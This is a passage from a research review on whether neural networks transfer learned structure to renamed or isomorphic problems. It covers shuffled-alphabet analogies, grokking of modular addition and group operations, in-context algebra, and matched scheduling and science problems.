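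Phillips and Halford's fifteen-unit network had failed in a similar way. It learned the answers it was trained on but did not link the new name to the right corner.

### Missing structure or a training method that bypasses it

In the city experiment, the map was visible before fine-tuning and could accommodate the new cities, so a missing map can't explain the failure. The cause of the failure in the planet experiment is harder to identify. The network may never have represented force, or fine-tuning may have destroyed or failed to use an existing representation.

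In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning is to blame. When they replicated the orbital experiment, they froze the network and trained only a linear readout. The readout recovered the inverse-square relationship between force and distance, with a correlation above 0.90 on conditions outside the training range. With methods that changed the network, the correlation could fall to about 0.05.

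They found that fine-tuning had greatly altered the deeper layers. The network had discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance from the sun, and relied on constants such as mass. This would be consistent with the false laws that contain masses but no distance. A likely cause is that fine-tuning begins with a new, random output layer. The first updates then adjust the hidden states to suit that layer, which may damage the representations learned in pretraining.

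Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. For a simulated supernova, the original training had failed to produce good predictions, but a fully fine-tuned network estimated the gas's internal energy with an average error of about 18 per cent, though with wide variation. It had evidently learned much of this during fine-tuning. Neither success nor failure after fine-tuning is therefore a reliable measure of what a network had learned beforehand.

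The frozen readout also has a weakness, because it may recover information that the network doesn't use. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, probes for force reached an R² of about 0.9 even in networks that represented the ellipse much more precisely. Probes may be able to estimate force roughly from other information about the orbit.

A fairer test would give both methods the same few correct forces and then test them on new solar systems. If the frozen network does well and the fine-tuned one doesn't, the network already had the useful structure and fine-tuning failed to use it. If both do badly, the structure may be missing, or the network may store it in a form that a linear readout can't use. The test should also include a frozen, untrained network as a control.

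## Letter-string analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Fine-tuning can damage a structure that a network already has. Letter-string analogies avoid this problem because the prompt supplies the new structure and the weights stay the same. An example in the ordinary alphabet is "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" Most people answer i j k m, because they read the change as "replace the last letter with the one after it" and apply it to the new string. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised these puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy using problems that require as little outside knowledge as possible.

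To make an isomorph, researchers put a different alphabetical order in the prompt. In one such order, the sixth to tenth letters are b f z t n, and the last six are p d i c s e. Suppose b f z t becomes b f z n. What does p d i c become? In this order n comes after t and s comes after c, so the answer is p d i s. Matching the letters by position gives the same puzzle in the ordinary alphabet:

| | Shuffled alphabet | Ordinary alphabet |
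| --- | --- | --- |
| Example | b f z t becomes b f z n | f g h i becomes f g h j |
| Question | p d i c | u v w x |
| Letter after the last one | s | y |
| Answer | p d i s | u v w y |

Problems in the ordinary and shuffled alphabets require the same operation. An alphabet runs in one direction, so only one matching between the two alphabets preserves "comes next", whereas the balloon puzzle had six matchings. But the shuffled alphabet reuses familiar letters, so a solver may still think of d after c, although the next letter is now s. Replacing the letters with a list of symbols removes that conflict.

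These puzzles can have more than one defensible answer. Someone who reads the first change as "replace the last letter with e" will answer i j k e. Researchers usually accept only the answer that most people prefer, so some answers marked wrong follow a consistent rule.

### People and GPT models

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved most types of letter-string puzzle better than the average student. In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West then shuffled the alphabet, and GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type.

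Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and several more from symbols. Their puzzles used six kinds of change: extending a sequence, replacing a letter with its successor or its predecessor, removing a repeated letter, correcting a wrong letter, and sorting. Harder puzzles added up to three twists, such as reversing the second string or making it longer. They recruited 263 people online, who solved 14 puzzles each, and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are the accuracies over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

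| | No twist | One twist | Two twists | Three twists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 75% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 49% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

On puzzles without a twist, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models got worse in the altered alphabets and did worst with symbols. This difference between people and models was smaller on harder puzzles. With one twist, people's accuracy also dropped with symbols, and with three twists, both people and models did poorly in every alphabet. The drop for symbols is also hard to interpret, because the simple symbol puzzles used only successors and predecessors, while the letter puzzles used all six kinds of change.

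To check whether the models failed because they couldn't read the new order, Lewis and Mitchell also asked them directly which letter came next or before. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, in both shuffled and symbol alphabets. It named the previous one correctly 97 per cent of the time where the shuffle had changed the order, and every time with symbols. GPT-3 was less reliable, naming the next letter correctly 82 per cent of the time where the order had changed. An inability to find neighboring letters therefore can't explain the failures, at least for GPT-4.

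The check is much easier than an analogy, though, because it gives the relation in words and requires one lookup. To solve an analogy, the models had to find the relation in the example and then look up a second letter, without writing any intermediate steps.

Lewis and Mitchell sorted samples of the wrong answers by hand. They found that 39 per cent of people's errors followed a different but consistent rule, compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's and 6 per cent of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which people very rarely did. Learned associations therefore caused some of the models' errors, as they may have in Mystery Blocksworld, but they can't be the main cause, because the symbols had no familiar order.

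### Children, Greek letters and symbols

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave easier puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. The test had five puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then five with the same rules in the Greek alphabet, and five more with a list of symbols that began `* @ % !`. Each model took the test about 55 times, with slightly different letters.

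| | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children in the ordinary alphabet and much worse with symbols. The symbol puzzles always came last, so practice may have made them easier for people, just as practice on one version of the Tower of Hanoi can help with another. But the models had the same opportunity to learn, because each prompt included the earlier puzzles and the model's answers.

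Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well on this in all three alphabets, although its analogies got worse with symbols. Llama did badly with symbols on both this task and the analogies, so it may simply have been unable to follow the symbols' order.

The second test used analogies with only one rule each. In every alphabet, the models had no difficulty with repetition, such as turning "c d" into "c d d". With symbols, all of them had trouble finding the symbol one place back or two places forward. Unlike repetition, those rules require knowing the new order of the symbols.

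### Counting letters with code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver must convert letters to positions in the list to compare them in an unfamiliar order, and that language models are known to count badly. They gave GPT-4 puzzles in the shuffled alphabet from the example above, with and without the ability to run code. Some puzzles used steps of one place and others steps of two.

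Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people, but with code its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. In one puzzle, q a h v became q a h m. GPT-4 wrote a program that numbered the letters from zero, although the prompt contained no instruction to do so. The last letter had moved from position 15 to 17, so GPT-4 moved the last letter of k w b f forward two places and correctly answered k w b t.

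The error counts that Webb and colleagues published give these scores with code, out of ten puzzles of each type:

| Kind of change | Steps of one | Steps of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 |
| Predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Correct a wrong letter | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 40 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

Code helped GPT-4 most where numbering the letters makes the answer obvious. It got nine extension puzzles with steps of two wrong, each time assuming a step of one instead of using code to measure the step. Sixteen of its 20 wrong answers on the correction puzzles followed a valid alternative rule.

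Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the written reasoning rather than from running code. Testing a version that could write out its reasoning but not run code would have separated the two effects.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation, arguing that a solver only needs to know what "next" means in the new order, not that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. Their check supports this, since GPT-4 could name the next letter without code and still failed many analogies. Counting is a better explanation for steps of two, which were harder for GPT-4 without code, but those were also harder for people.

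Webb and colleagues answer the objection that GPT-4 was only reciting familiar puzzles. It solved new ones, explained its correct answers accurately, and did about as well with a second shuffled alphabet that they had just invented. But GPT-4 used code to solve them. The program converts the letters to ordinary numbers, applies the rule and converts the result back, so it does much of the translation that the shuffled alphabet was designed to test. GPT-4 deserves credit for choosing that translation, but the result shows transfer by a model with a tool. It doesn't show whether the network can work in an unfamiliar order using its hidden states alone.

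### Heads that turn words into variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined whether Llama-3-70B internally represents a pattern independently of its words. The three-word patterns were ABA, in which the third word repeats the first, and ABB, in which it repeats the second. Given two complete examples and the first two words of a third, the model supplied the correct last word 95 per cent of the time, although the words were random.

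Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that appear to work in sequence:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark the last word of each example as an A or a B, according to which earlier word it repeats.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict whether the missing word is an A or a B.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that plays this part in the unfinished example.

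To locate the first two groups, the researchers compared prompts in which the same word plays different parts. "Apple sand apple" and "sand apple apple" both end in "apple", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. If a head carries the part and not the word, copying its output from the second prompt into the first should make the model complete "lime fig" with "fig" instead of "lime". They measured the effect as

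s = [L*(fig) − L*(lime)] − [L(fig) − L(lime)],

where L is the model's score for a word before the copying and L* is its score afterwards. A second comparison kept the pattern and swapped the words, which identified the retrieval heads. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of any group, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all the heads were off. The first two groups still carried some information about the particular words, so their code is only approximately abstract.

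*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested whether the code still works when the words change. Wessel copied the output of symbolic induction heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. In Llama 3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 60 to 83 per cent, whether or not the two prompts shared any words. In two smaller models, copying between prompts with different words gave about 69 and 52 per cent of the benefit of copying between prompts with shared words. This is direct evidence that a model can use the same code for differently worded versions of a pattern.

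No one appears to have tested these heads on a shuffled alphabet. Yang and colleagues later extended their work to letter strings, and Wessel found that the same heads are involved there, but her examples use the ordinary alphabet. The ABA and ABB patterns depend only on whether two words are the same, and Stevenson and colleagues found that models could apply such rules to unfamiliar symbols. In a shuffled alphabet, a head would have to mark a letter as "the one after t", which it can determine only from the list in the prompt. The heads may therefore explain how models do the part of the task they are good at, but why they fail at the rest is still unexplained.

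Whether a network learns to treat words as variables may depend on how varied its training is. Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the same patterns in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* In some runs, each word appeared only as an A or only as a B during training, and in the opposite role in the test. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed this test, but those with much larger vocabularies passed. Even a network without attention heads passed. Ordinary text nearly always lists the letters in one order, so language models may see too few other orders to learn to treat alphabetical order as a variable.

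### Finding the relation in the example

Of the four steps of transfer, expressing the answer is the least likely to have caused these failures, because the models could write repeated symbols correctly. Operating is also unlikely to be the main cause, because GPT-4o applied the same rules well in the ordinary alphabet, and GPT-4 applied successor rules almost perfectly once code had numbered the letters.

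The evidence points mostly to encoding. Claude 3.5 could find the symbol before another when the question said "before", but had trouble recognizing that relation from an example. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, similarly attributes Lewis and Mitchell's results to problems with retrieving relevant knowledge, abstracting from the examples and re-representing them, all of which belong mainly to encoding.

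Holding may also have contributed to the models' failures, because Stevenson and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens. A model had to find the relation and apply it to a new string without writing out any steps. In Blocksworld, QwQ-32B's encoding of the renamed actions kept improving for about 7,000 tokens of written reasoning. The models in the letter-string comparisons had no comparable opportunity, and there seem to be no published results on the same puzzles for the reasoning models of 2026. The failures show that the models tested couldn't encode a new order immediately, but not that they were unable to encode it at all.

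## Algebra in which the symbols change meaning

The language models in the letter-string experiments had already learned the usual alphabetical order when a prompt gave them a different one. Small networks trained from scratch on algebra have no such earlier learning to interfere with the task. In algebra, researchers can also specify exactly which structure two problems share.

### Multiplication disguised as addition

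A group is a collection of things with an operation that combines any two of them into a member of the same collection. A group follows three rules. When several members are combined in a row, the result doesn't depend on which neighboring pair is combined first, as long as the members stay in the same order. One member, called the identity, leaves any member it is combined with unchanged. Every member has an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity.

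The numbers 0 to 5 form a group under addition modulo 6, where sums wrap around as on a clock with six hours, so 4 + 5 gives 3. The identity is 0. The numbers 1 to 6 form a group under multiplication modulo 7, where the remainder after division by 7 replaces each product. Here the identity is 1. The powers of 3 show that the two groups are isomorphic:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
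| 3 to that power, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents. For example, 2 times 4 is 8, which is 1 modulo 7. In the table, 2 has exponent 2 and 4 has exponent 4. These sum to 6, which is 0 modulo 6, and 0 is the exponent of 1. This method works for all 36 products. Of the 720 ways to pair the two sets of numbers, only this one and a similar one based on powers of 5 preserve every result. A solver that can add modulo 6 and has the table can therefore multiply modulo 7.

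### Numbers as rotations

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It memorized those sums first, and became almost perfect on the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

From the network's weights, they worked out that it adds by rotating. On the six-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 60 degrees, so 2 is a turn of 120 degrees and 4 a turn of 240. Together they make a full circle, which is 0. Modulo 113, the network does this at several frequencies. At frequency k it turns the number a through the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. It then combines two numbers with identities such as

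cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The score for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies w, and this score is highest when c is correct.

The main network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At k = 14, for example, eight steps almost complete a circle, so an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the others instead, performance improved slightly. Which frequencies a network adopts depends on its random starting weights, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular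 Addition* (2026).

The rotations are a homomorphism, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, point out. If ρ(a) is the rotation for a, then

ρ(a + b) = ρ(a)ρ(b),

so adding two numbers and then rotating gives the same result as performing the two rotations in turn. In algebra the term also covers one-to-one mappings, and because 113 is prime, each of these rotations is one-to-one.

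Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of the same method in networks trained on other groups, such as the 120 ways to reorder five items. They propose that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and outputs the answer that best matches the product. Some of these mappings give several reorderings the same matrix. The simplest of these records only whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps.

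### The rival account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same reorderings and described a different algorithm. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, and combining each of its members with one fixed element of the larger group gives a coset. In addition modulo 6, the numbers 0 and 3 form a subgroup, with the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Among the reorderings of five items, those that put item 5 first form a coset.

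On this account, a typical unit in the network receives one number for the first reordering and another for the second, and the two cancel exactly when the combined reordering is in a particular coset. There are 25 cosets of the form "item i is in position j", and knowing which of them contain the combined reordering is enough to identify it. In the even-or-odd case, which is the easiest to follow, the unit receives +1 if the first reordering is even and −1 if it is odd, with the signs reversed for the second. The numbers cancel when both reorderings are even or both are odd, which is when the combined reordering is even.

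These units pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into zero, so a single unit can't distinguish a negative sum from a true zero. If the coset account is right, units that respond equally to positive and negative sums should work better. When Stander and colleagues made that change to trained networks, accuracy was perfect and the average loss, which measures how far the scores are from ideal, fell. They argue that the matrix multiplication account would not predict this. Apart from the even-or-odd case, they found no sign of matrix multiplication, and they think most of the evidence for it fits the coset account equally well. The dispute is a practical example of a problem Sutter and colleagues raised in theory, that more than one algorithm can seem to fit the same network.

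Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) brought the two accounts closer together in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. For reorderings of four items, these vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. The reorderings that move one given corner to another form a coset, so the matrices and the cosets describe the same geometry.

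Wu and colleagues also turned their explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network and runs three times faster than trying every input. For reorderings of five items, it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of their networks. For the other networks, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof is too loose. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

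Because 113 is prime, the group of numbers under addition modulo 113 has no subgroups except zero alone and the whole group, so its only cosets are single numbers and the whole group. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, therefore define "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that lie close together on a unit's circle. Each unit responds to one such set, and the network finds the answer where the sets overlap. They argue that this description covers the earlier accounts of modular addition and agrees with the coset findings for reorderings.

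The two sides already agreed that individual units specialize. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that this happens in an idealized two-layer network trained on a group's whole multiplication table. Each unit almost surely settles on one basic matrix mapping (one that doesn't split into smaller ones) and its complex conjugate. The proof explains why units specialize, but it doesn't show which of the two accounts of how the network uses this specialization is correct.

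### Exact structure, fixed names

On either account, these networks represent the group's structure exactly and use it to answer. But Chughtai and colleagues found that the first and last layers are memorized lookup tables that link each symbol to its matrices. A network of this kind trained to add modulo 6 would always place the symbol "3" at 180 degrees. If someone gave it 3 and 5 and wanted their product modulo 7, which is 1, the network would answer 2, their sum modulo 6. To multiply, it would have to place "3" at 60 degrees, but its input contains only the two numbers and no sign that their meaning has changed.

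Such a network can operate on the structure but cannot encode a renamed problem or express the answer. A person with the table of powers could do both, by looking up the exponents for the network to add and then converting the sum back. A slide rule multiplies ordinary numbers in much the same way, by adding lengths that stand for logarithms.

Developers could also keep the trained network and retrain only its lookup tables. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) describes a related experiment that starts from "pre-grokked" embeddings or whole transformers and measures accuracy on modular addition, subtraction and multiplication. Subtraction closely matches addition, because replacing the second number with its negative turns one into the other. Multiplication isn't isomorphic to addition with the same modulus. For example, the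 numbers 1 to 112 under multiplication modulo 113 have the structure of addition modulo 112, and 0 isn't part of that group.

An exact test would therefore be to train a network to add modulo 112, freeze everything except the lookup tables, and retrain those on some of the products modulo 113. With the right tables, the frozen part could in principle solve the new task perfectly, but training might not find them. In Phillips and Halford's fifteen-unit network, training did not find even three suitable numbers.

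### New meanings in every sequence

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, removed the fixed meanings. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 200 facts such as "hp = e", which means that h combined with p gives e. Each sequence drew on one or more groups and assigned their members at random to letters from a 16-letter vocabulary, so h might be the identity in one sequence and something else in the next. The training groups were addition modulo each number from 3 to 10 and the symmetries of the triangle, square and pentagon.

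One of their shorter examples contains 24 facts about two groups. Without the repeats, and sorted by group, they are:

- cn = c, cp = h, ef = h, eh = n, fe = h, fh = c, hh = f, hp = e, nc = c, ne = e, pc = h, pf = n, pp = f
- ba = i, bi = l, il = i, la = a, li = i

In the first group, the letters n, h, f, c, p and e behave like 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 under addition modulo 6. They also behave like 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 under multiplication modulo 7, since the two groups have the same structure. The answer to "hc" is therefore p, because 1 + 3 = 4 modulo 6 and 3 × 6 = 4 modulo 7.

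A solver can also find that hc = p without assigning numbers to the letters. The product hc must be one of the group's six letters. Two different letters combined with h on the left can't give the same result, so hp = e and hh = f rule out e and f. The same holds with c on the right, so nc = c and pc = h rule out c and h. That leaves n and p. Since n is the identity, eh = n means e is the inverse of h. An inverse works from either side and no element has two, so hc can't be n and must be p.

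With enough facts, the trained network reached up to 99.4 per cent accuracy on questions it couldn't answer by copying, because neither the answer nor its reverse had appeared earlier. Larger groups needed more facts, with about 200 for the ten symmetries of the pentagon and 75 to 100 for the smaller symmetry groups.

The network did about as well on three groups of eight members that aren't isomorphic to any group in its training data, so renaming alone can't account for the result. It also did well on semigroups, which need not have an identity or inverses. When it couldn't copy, it never scored above 50 per cent on quasigroups, where bracketing can matter. It scored close to zero on arbitrary tables, but no solver could do well on these, because the other entries give no information about a missing one.

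### Rules in place of a map

Todd and colleagues proposed five methods that could produce the answers and built a separate test for each. The examples in the table come from the sequence with 24 facts.

| Method | Question | How the answer follows | Accuracy with 50 facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | bi | bi = l appears earlier | 100% |
| Copy the reverse | ph | hp = e, so ph is probably e | 98% |
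| Spot the identity | pn | nc = c shows that n changes nothing, so the answer is p | 99% |
| Eliminate | hc | other facts rule out every letter but p | 97% |
| Chain facts | cf | f = pp, so cf = (cp)p = hp = e | 60% |

They then changed the network's internal activity to find out how it uses the first four. A single attention head does most of the copying. It also copies reversed facts, even for groups such as the symmetries of a square, where reversing the order can change the result. For identity questions, one head raises the scores of both letters in the question and another lowers the score of the identity. When the researchers pushed the hidden state in the direction that marks identity questions, the network answered with one of the letters in the question 99.2 per cent of the time, although neither was correct.

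For elimination, the network combines two sets, the letters that belong to the group and the letters that other facts rule out. The researchers trained a search for the part of the hidden state that carries the first set and found 16 directions, as many as there are letters. Copying this part from one sequence into another produced the predicted answer more than 99 per cent of the time. The attention heads also support this account, which matters because Sutter and colleagues showed that a trained search can produce misleading features. One head attends mainly to the answers of facts that share the question's left letter and lowers those answers' scores, and another does the same for the right letter.

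The hidden state therefore seems to record which letters are still possible, and nothing in these results resembles a circle with the letters placed around it. The weak score on chaining supports this. Accuracy was 60 per cent with 50 facts and fell to 40 per cent with 200, whereas a network that had worked out that c is 3 and f is 2 would answer cf as easily as any other question. The network may also use some other method, since it solved 87.3 per cent of the questions where copying is impossible, and the remaining three methods could account for 84.7 per cent, averaged over sequences of different lengths. Even where one of these methods could solve a question, the network may not have used it.

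Phillips and Halford's argument implies that this network must have whatever structure stays the same between sequences, but that structure can be very general. The network uses rules that hold in every group, or in most of the groups it has seen, and reads the details of the particular group from the prompt. It transfers to isomorphs almost perfectly without matching the letters to a stored copy of addition modulo 6.

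### What the training data rewards

In ordinary modular addition, a symbol's meaning never changes, so training can reduce errors by attaching a fixed angle to it. When the meaning changes with every sequence, no angle is right more often than any other. The network also couldn't realistically memorize a table for each assignment, because there are 2,882,880 ways to write addition modulo 6 alone with 16 letters. Only methods that work under every assignment keep reducing the error. The Othello networks had at most 20 vocabularies, few enough for a network to keep a separate representation of the board for each.

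Putting more groups into each sequence also helped. Todd and colleagues found that this made the training task harder, but the networks learned sooner to answer questions that copying couldn't solve, and tended to do better on them. One likely reason is that copying solves fewer of the training questions when each sequence covers more groups. But this variety was not enough for the narrowest networks. Accuracy was 13 per cent with hidden states of 128 numbers, 61 per cent with 256, and at least 95 per cent with 512 or more.

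A network trained on fixed symbols needs no examples in the prompt, but it can't handle renamed symbols. Training on changing symbols lets a network handle new names, but it then needs some facts in the prompt, even for a group it saw many times in training. A few facts are enough for high accuracy on small groups, while larger groups need many more.

### From small networks to language models

Large language models train on text in which some symbols keep their meaning and others change it. Number words and digits nearly always mean the same thing, and Todd and colleagues cite several studies that found periodic codes for numbers in pretrained models, much like the rotations in small networks. But the value of x changes from one algebra exercise to the next, and programmers constantly reuse short variable names. Llama-3-70B has attention heads that treat words as variables, which suggests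 that large models also learn something from text in which symbols change meaning.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) shows by explicit construction how a transformer can recognize a template in its prompt and fill it with new symbols. The construction does not show whether trained language models work this way.

The algebra results may not carry over directly to planning problems, because the small network's letters had no other meanings that could interfere, unlike "attack" in Mystery Blocksworld. Each of the network's sequences also contained up to 200 worked facts, whereas a planning prompt usually includes each rule once and an example or two.

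Researchers could use the two groups from the start of the section as a simple test of a language model by presenting the same facts in three forms: as multiplication modulo 7 with ordinary digits, with letters in place of the digits, and with the digits shuffled so that each stands for another. A model that relies on fixed codes for numbers should do best with the ordinary digits and worst with the shuffled ones, while one that works only from the facts in the prompt should do equally well with all three.

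## Planning and science problems posed in matched versions

Researchers have given general-purpose language models matched versions of scheduling, science and mathematics problems. In all the experiments below, the researchers looked only at what the models wrote, not at their hidden states.

### One salad in three forms

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Lin, Hofmann and colleagues used everyday scheduling problems. One is about making a salad. Preparing the salad takes 30 minutes, preparing the dressing takes 10, and dressing and serving the salad takes 5 and has to come last. The solver must find the shortest possible time, given unlimited help. Two people can prepare the salad and the dressing at once, so the answer is 30 + 5 = 35 minutes. The same problem looks like this in text, as a graph and as code:

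| | Text | Graph | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salad takes 30 minutes | Step 1 (30 min) | `'1': '30 min'` | `811: (639, 30.0)` |
| Dressing takes 10 minutes | Step 2 (10 min) | `'2': '10 min'` | `811: (339, 10.0)` |
| Serving takes 5 minutes and follows the salad | Step 3 (5 min); step 1 must precede step 3 | `'3': '5 min'`, `'1': ['3']` | `639: (621, 5.0)` |
| What to find | Shortest possible time | Longest path from START to END | Output of a longest-path function |
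| Answer | 35 min | 35 min | 35.0 |

The code version gives each step a random number and puts the step's duration on the link leading to that step. The answers agree because a job can't finish before its slowest chain of steps does.

But the text version leaves more for the solver to work out. The graph version states the task as finding the longest path, and the code version includes the algorithm. A solver given the text has to realize that the shortest time equals the length of the longest chain.

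### What training on one version did for another

Lin and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Olmo 2 families on 1,364 problems in one version, then tested them on 225 problems in all three versions. The four training methods were learning from answers alone, imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, learning from the model's own correct solutions, and reinforcement learning.

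Training on graph or code versions of the problems tended to give high accuracy on those versions but didn't reliably improve accuracy on the text versions. Even when accuracy on text rose significantly, it stayed well below accuracy on the trained version. Larger models showed the same pattern. The advantage of reinforcement learning shrank when models were tested on a different version from the one they were trained on.

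The errors suggest that the models failed to encode the text as a graph. Although it had been trained to find longest paths in graphs, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters added up the times of all six steps in a fishing trip and answered 85 minutes. The right answer is 80, the length of the longest path, because one person can buy the rod while another buys the bait.

Lin and colleagues then tried training the same model in two stages with reinforcement learning:

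| Training | Accuracy on text |
| --- | --- |
| Text, 40 steps | 53.8% |
| Text, 80 steps | 69.8% |
| Graphs, 40 steps, then text, 40 steps | 78.2% |
| Text, 40 steps, then graphs, 40 steps | 43.1% |
| Code, 40 steps, then text, 40 steps | 38.2% |

Training on graphs before text raised accuracy by 24 points over the same amount of text training alone, and by 8 points over using text for the whole training budget. The small model matched GPT-4o, which scored 78.2 per cent without extra training. A model trained on graphs and then code solved 78.7 per cent of the code problems, while one trained on code throughout solved 37.3 per cent.

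Graph training had therefore helped in a way that an immediate test on text did not reveal. Nayigizente and Richard found a similar delay when people went from one monster problem to another. In a problem about mowing a lawn, the model trained only on text followed a single chain of steps and answered 75 minutes. The model also trained on graphs listed both chains, compared them and correctly answered 85.

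A shared structure was not enough for the first stage of training to help, though. The code problems match the text problems as exactly as the graphs do, but training on code first left the model worse at text than skipping the first stage. Lin and colleagues point out that the model had learned the code version poorly, reaching only 33.8 per cent accuracy after 40 steps. Training on text first and graphs second also lowered text accuracy, from 53.8 to 43.1 per cent, probably because the graph training overwrote some of what the model had learned about text.

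Some of the benefit may be unrelated to the shared structure. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on mathematics as code and then in words solved 23.0 per cent of physics problems, compared with 13.5 per cent after training only on mathematics in words. The mathematics and physics problems were not isomorphs, so the first stage must have taught something more general. A control group trained on a different graph task, such as counting links, would show how much of the scheduling gain came from this more general learning. The scheduling gain was also much smaller in Olmo 2 7B, the only other model Lin and colleagues tried, which scored 63.1 per cent with the graph stage and 61.3 per cent without it.

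Lin and colleagues interpret successful transfer as analogy, in which the model solves a new problem by drawing on its similarity to a few very similar ones. They scored the similarity of two problems by their step durations (weighted 0.4) and their pattern of dependencies (0.6). After two-stage training, accuracy on text correlated at 0.265 with similarity to a closely matching training problem and at 0.245 with the number of fairly similar ones. The evidence for analogy is weak, because the small difference between these correlations could easily be chance and each is the best of about ten they calculated.

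### Pairs from two sciences

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, tried to separate missing knowledge from missing structure with 144 pairs of science problems. They write K(q) for the formulas, constants and named things that a solver must know to solve problem q. Two problems q and q′ are an isomorphic pair if they meet four conditions:

1. They come from different sciences.
2. Their solutions have the same type of structure, such as recalling a formula and substituting values.
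3. A one-to-one matching φ from K(q) onto K(q′) turns the solution of q into the solution of q′ when φ(k) replaces each item k.
4. K(q) and K(q′) have nothing in common.

In one pair, the physics problem is about liquid flowing through a pipe at 18 meters per second where the pipe is 2 cm wide, and the solver must find its speed where the pipe is 3 cm wide. In the chemistry problem, gas passes through a membrane at 0.12 moles per square centimeter per second where the area is 4 cm², and the solver must find the rate where the area is 6 cm². In both, rate times area stays constant, so the answers are

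18 × 2²/3² = 8 and 0.12 × 4/6 = 0.08.

The match isn't perfect, because only the pipe problem requires squaring the widths to compare areas. Another pair matches the ideal gas law, which needs only multiplication and division, with a formula for acidity that needs a square root and a logarithm. These pairs match much less closely than the isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi do. A language model wrote the partner problems, and at least one has a wrong official answer. The official answer to that problem, a probability about a salt solution, is 0.6247, the same as its partner's, but the numbers in the problem give about 0.88.

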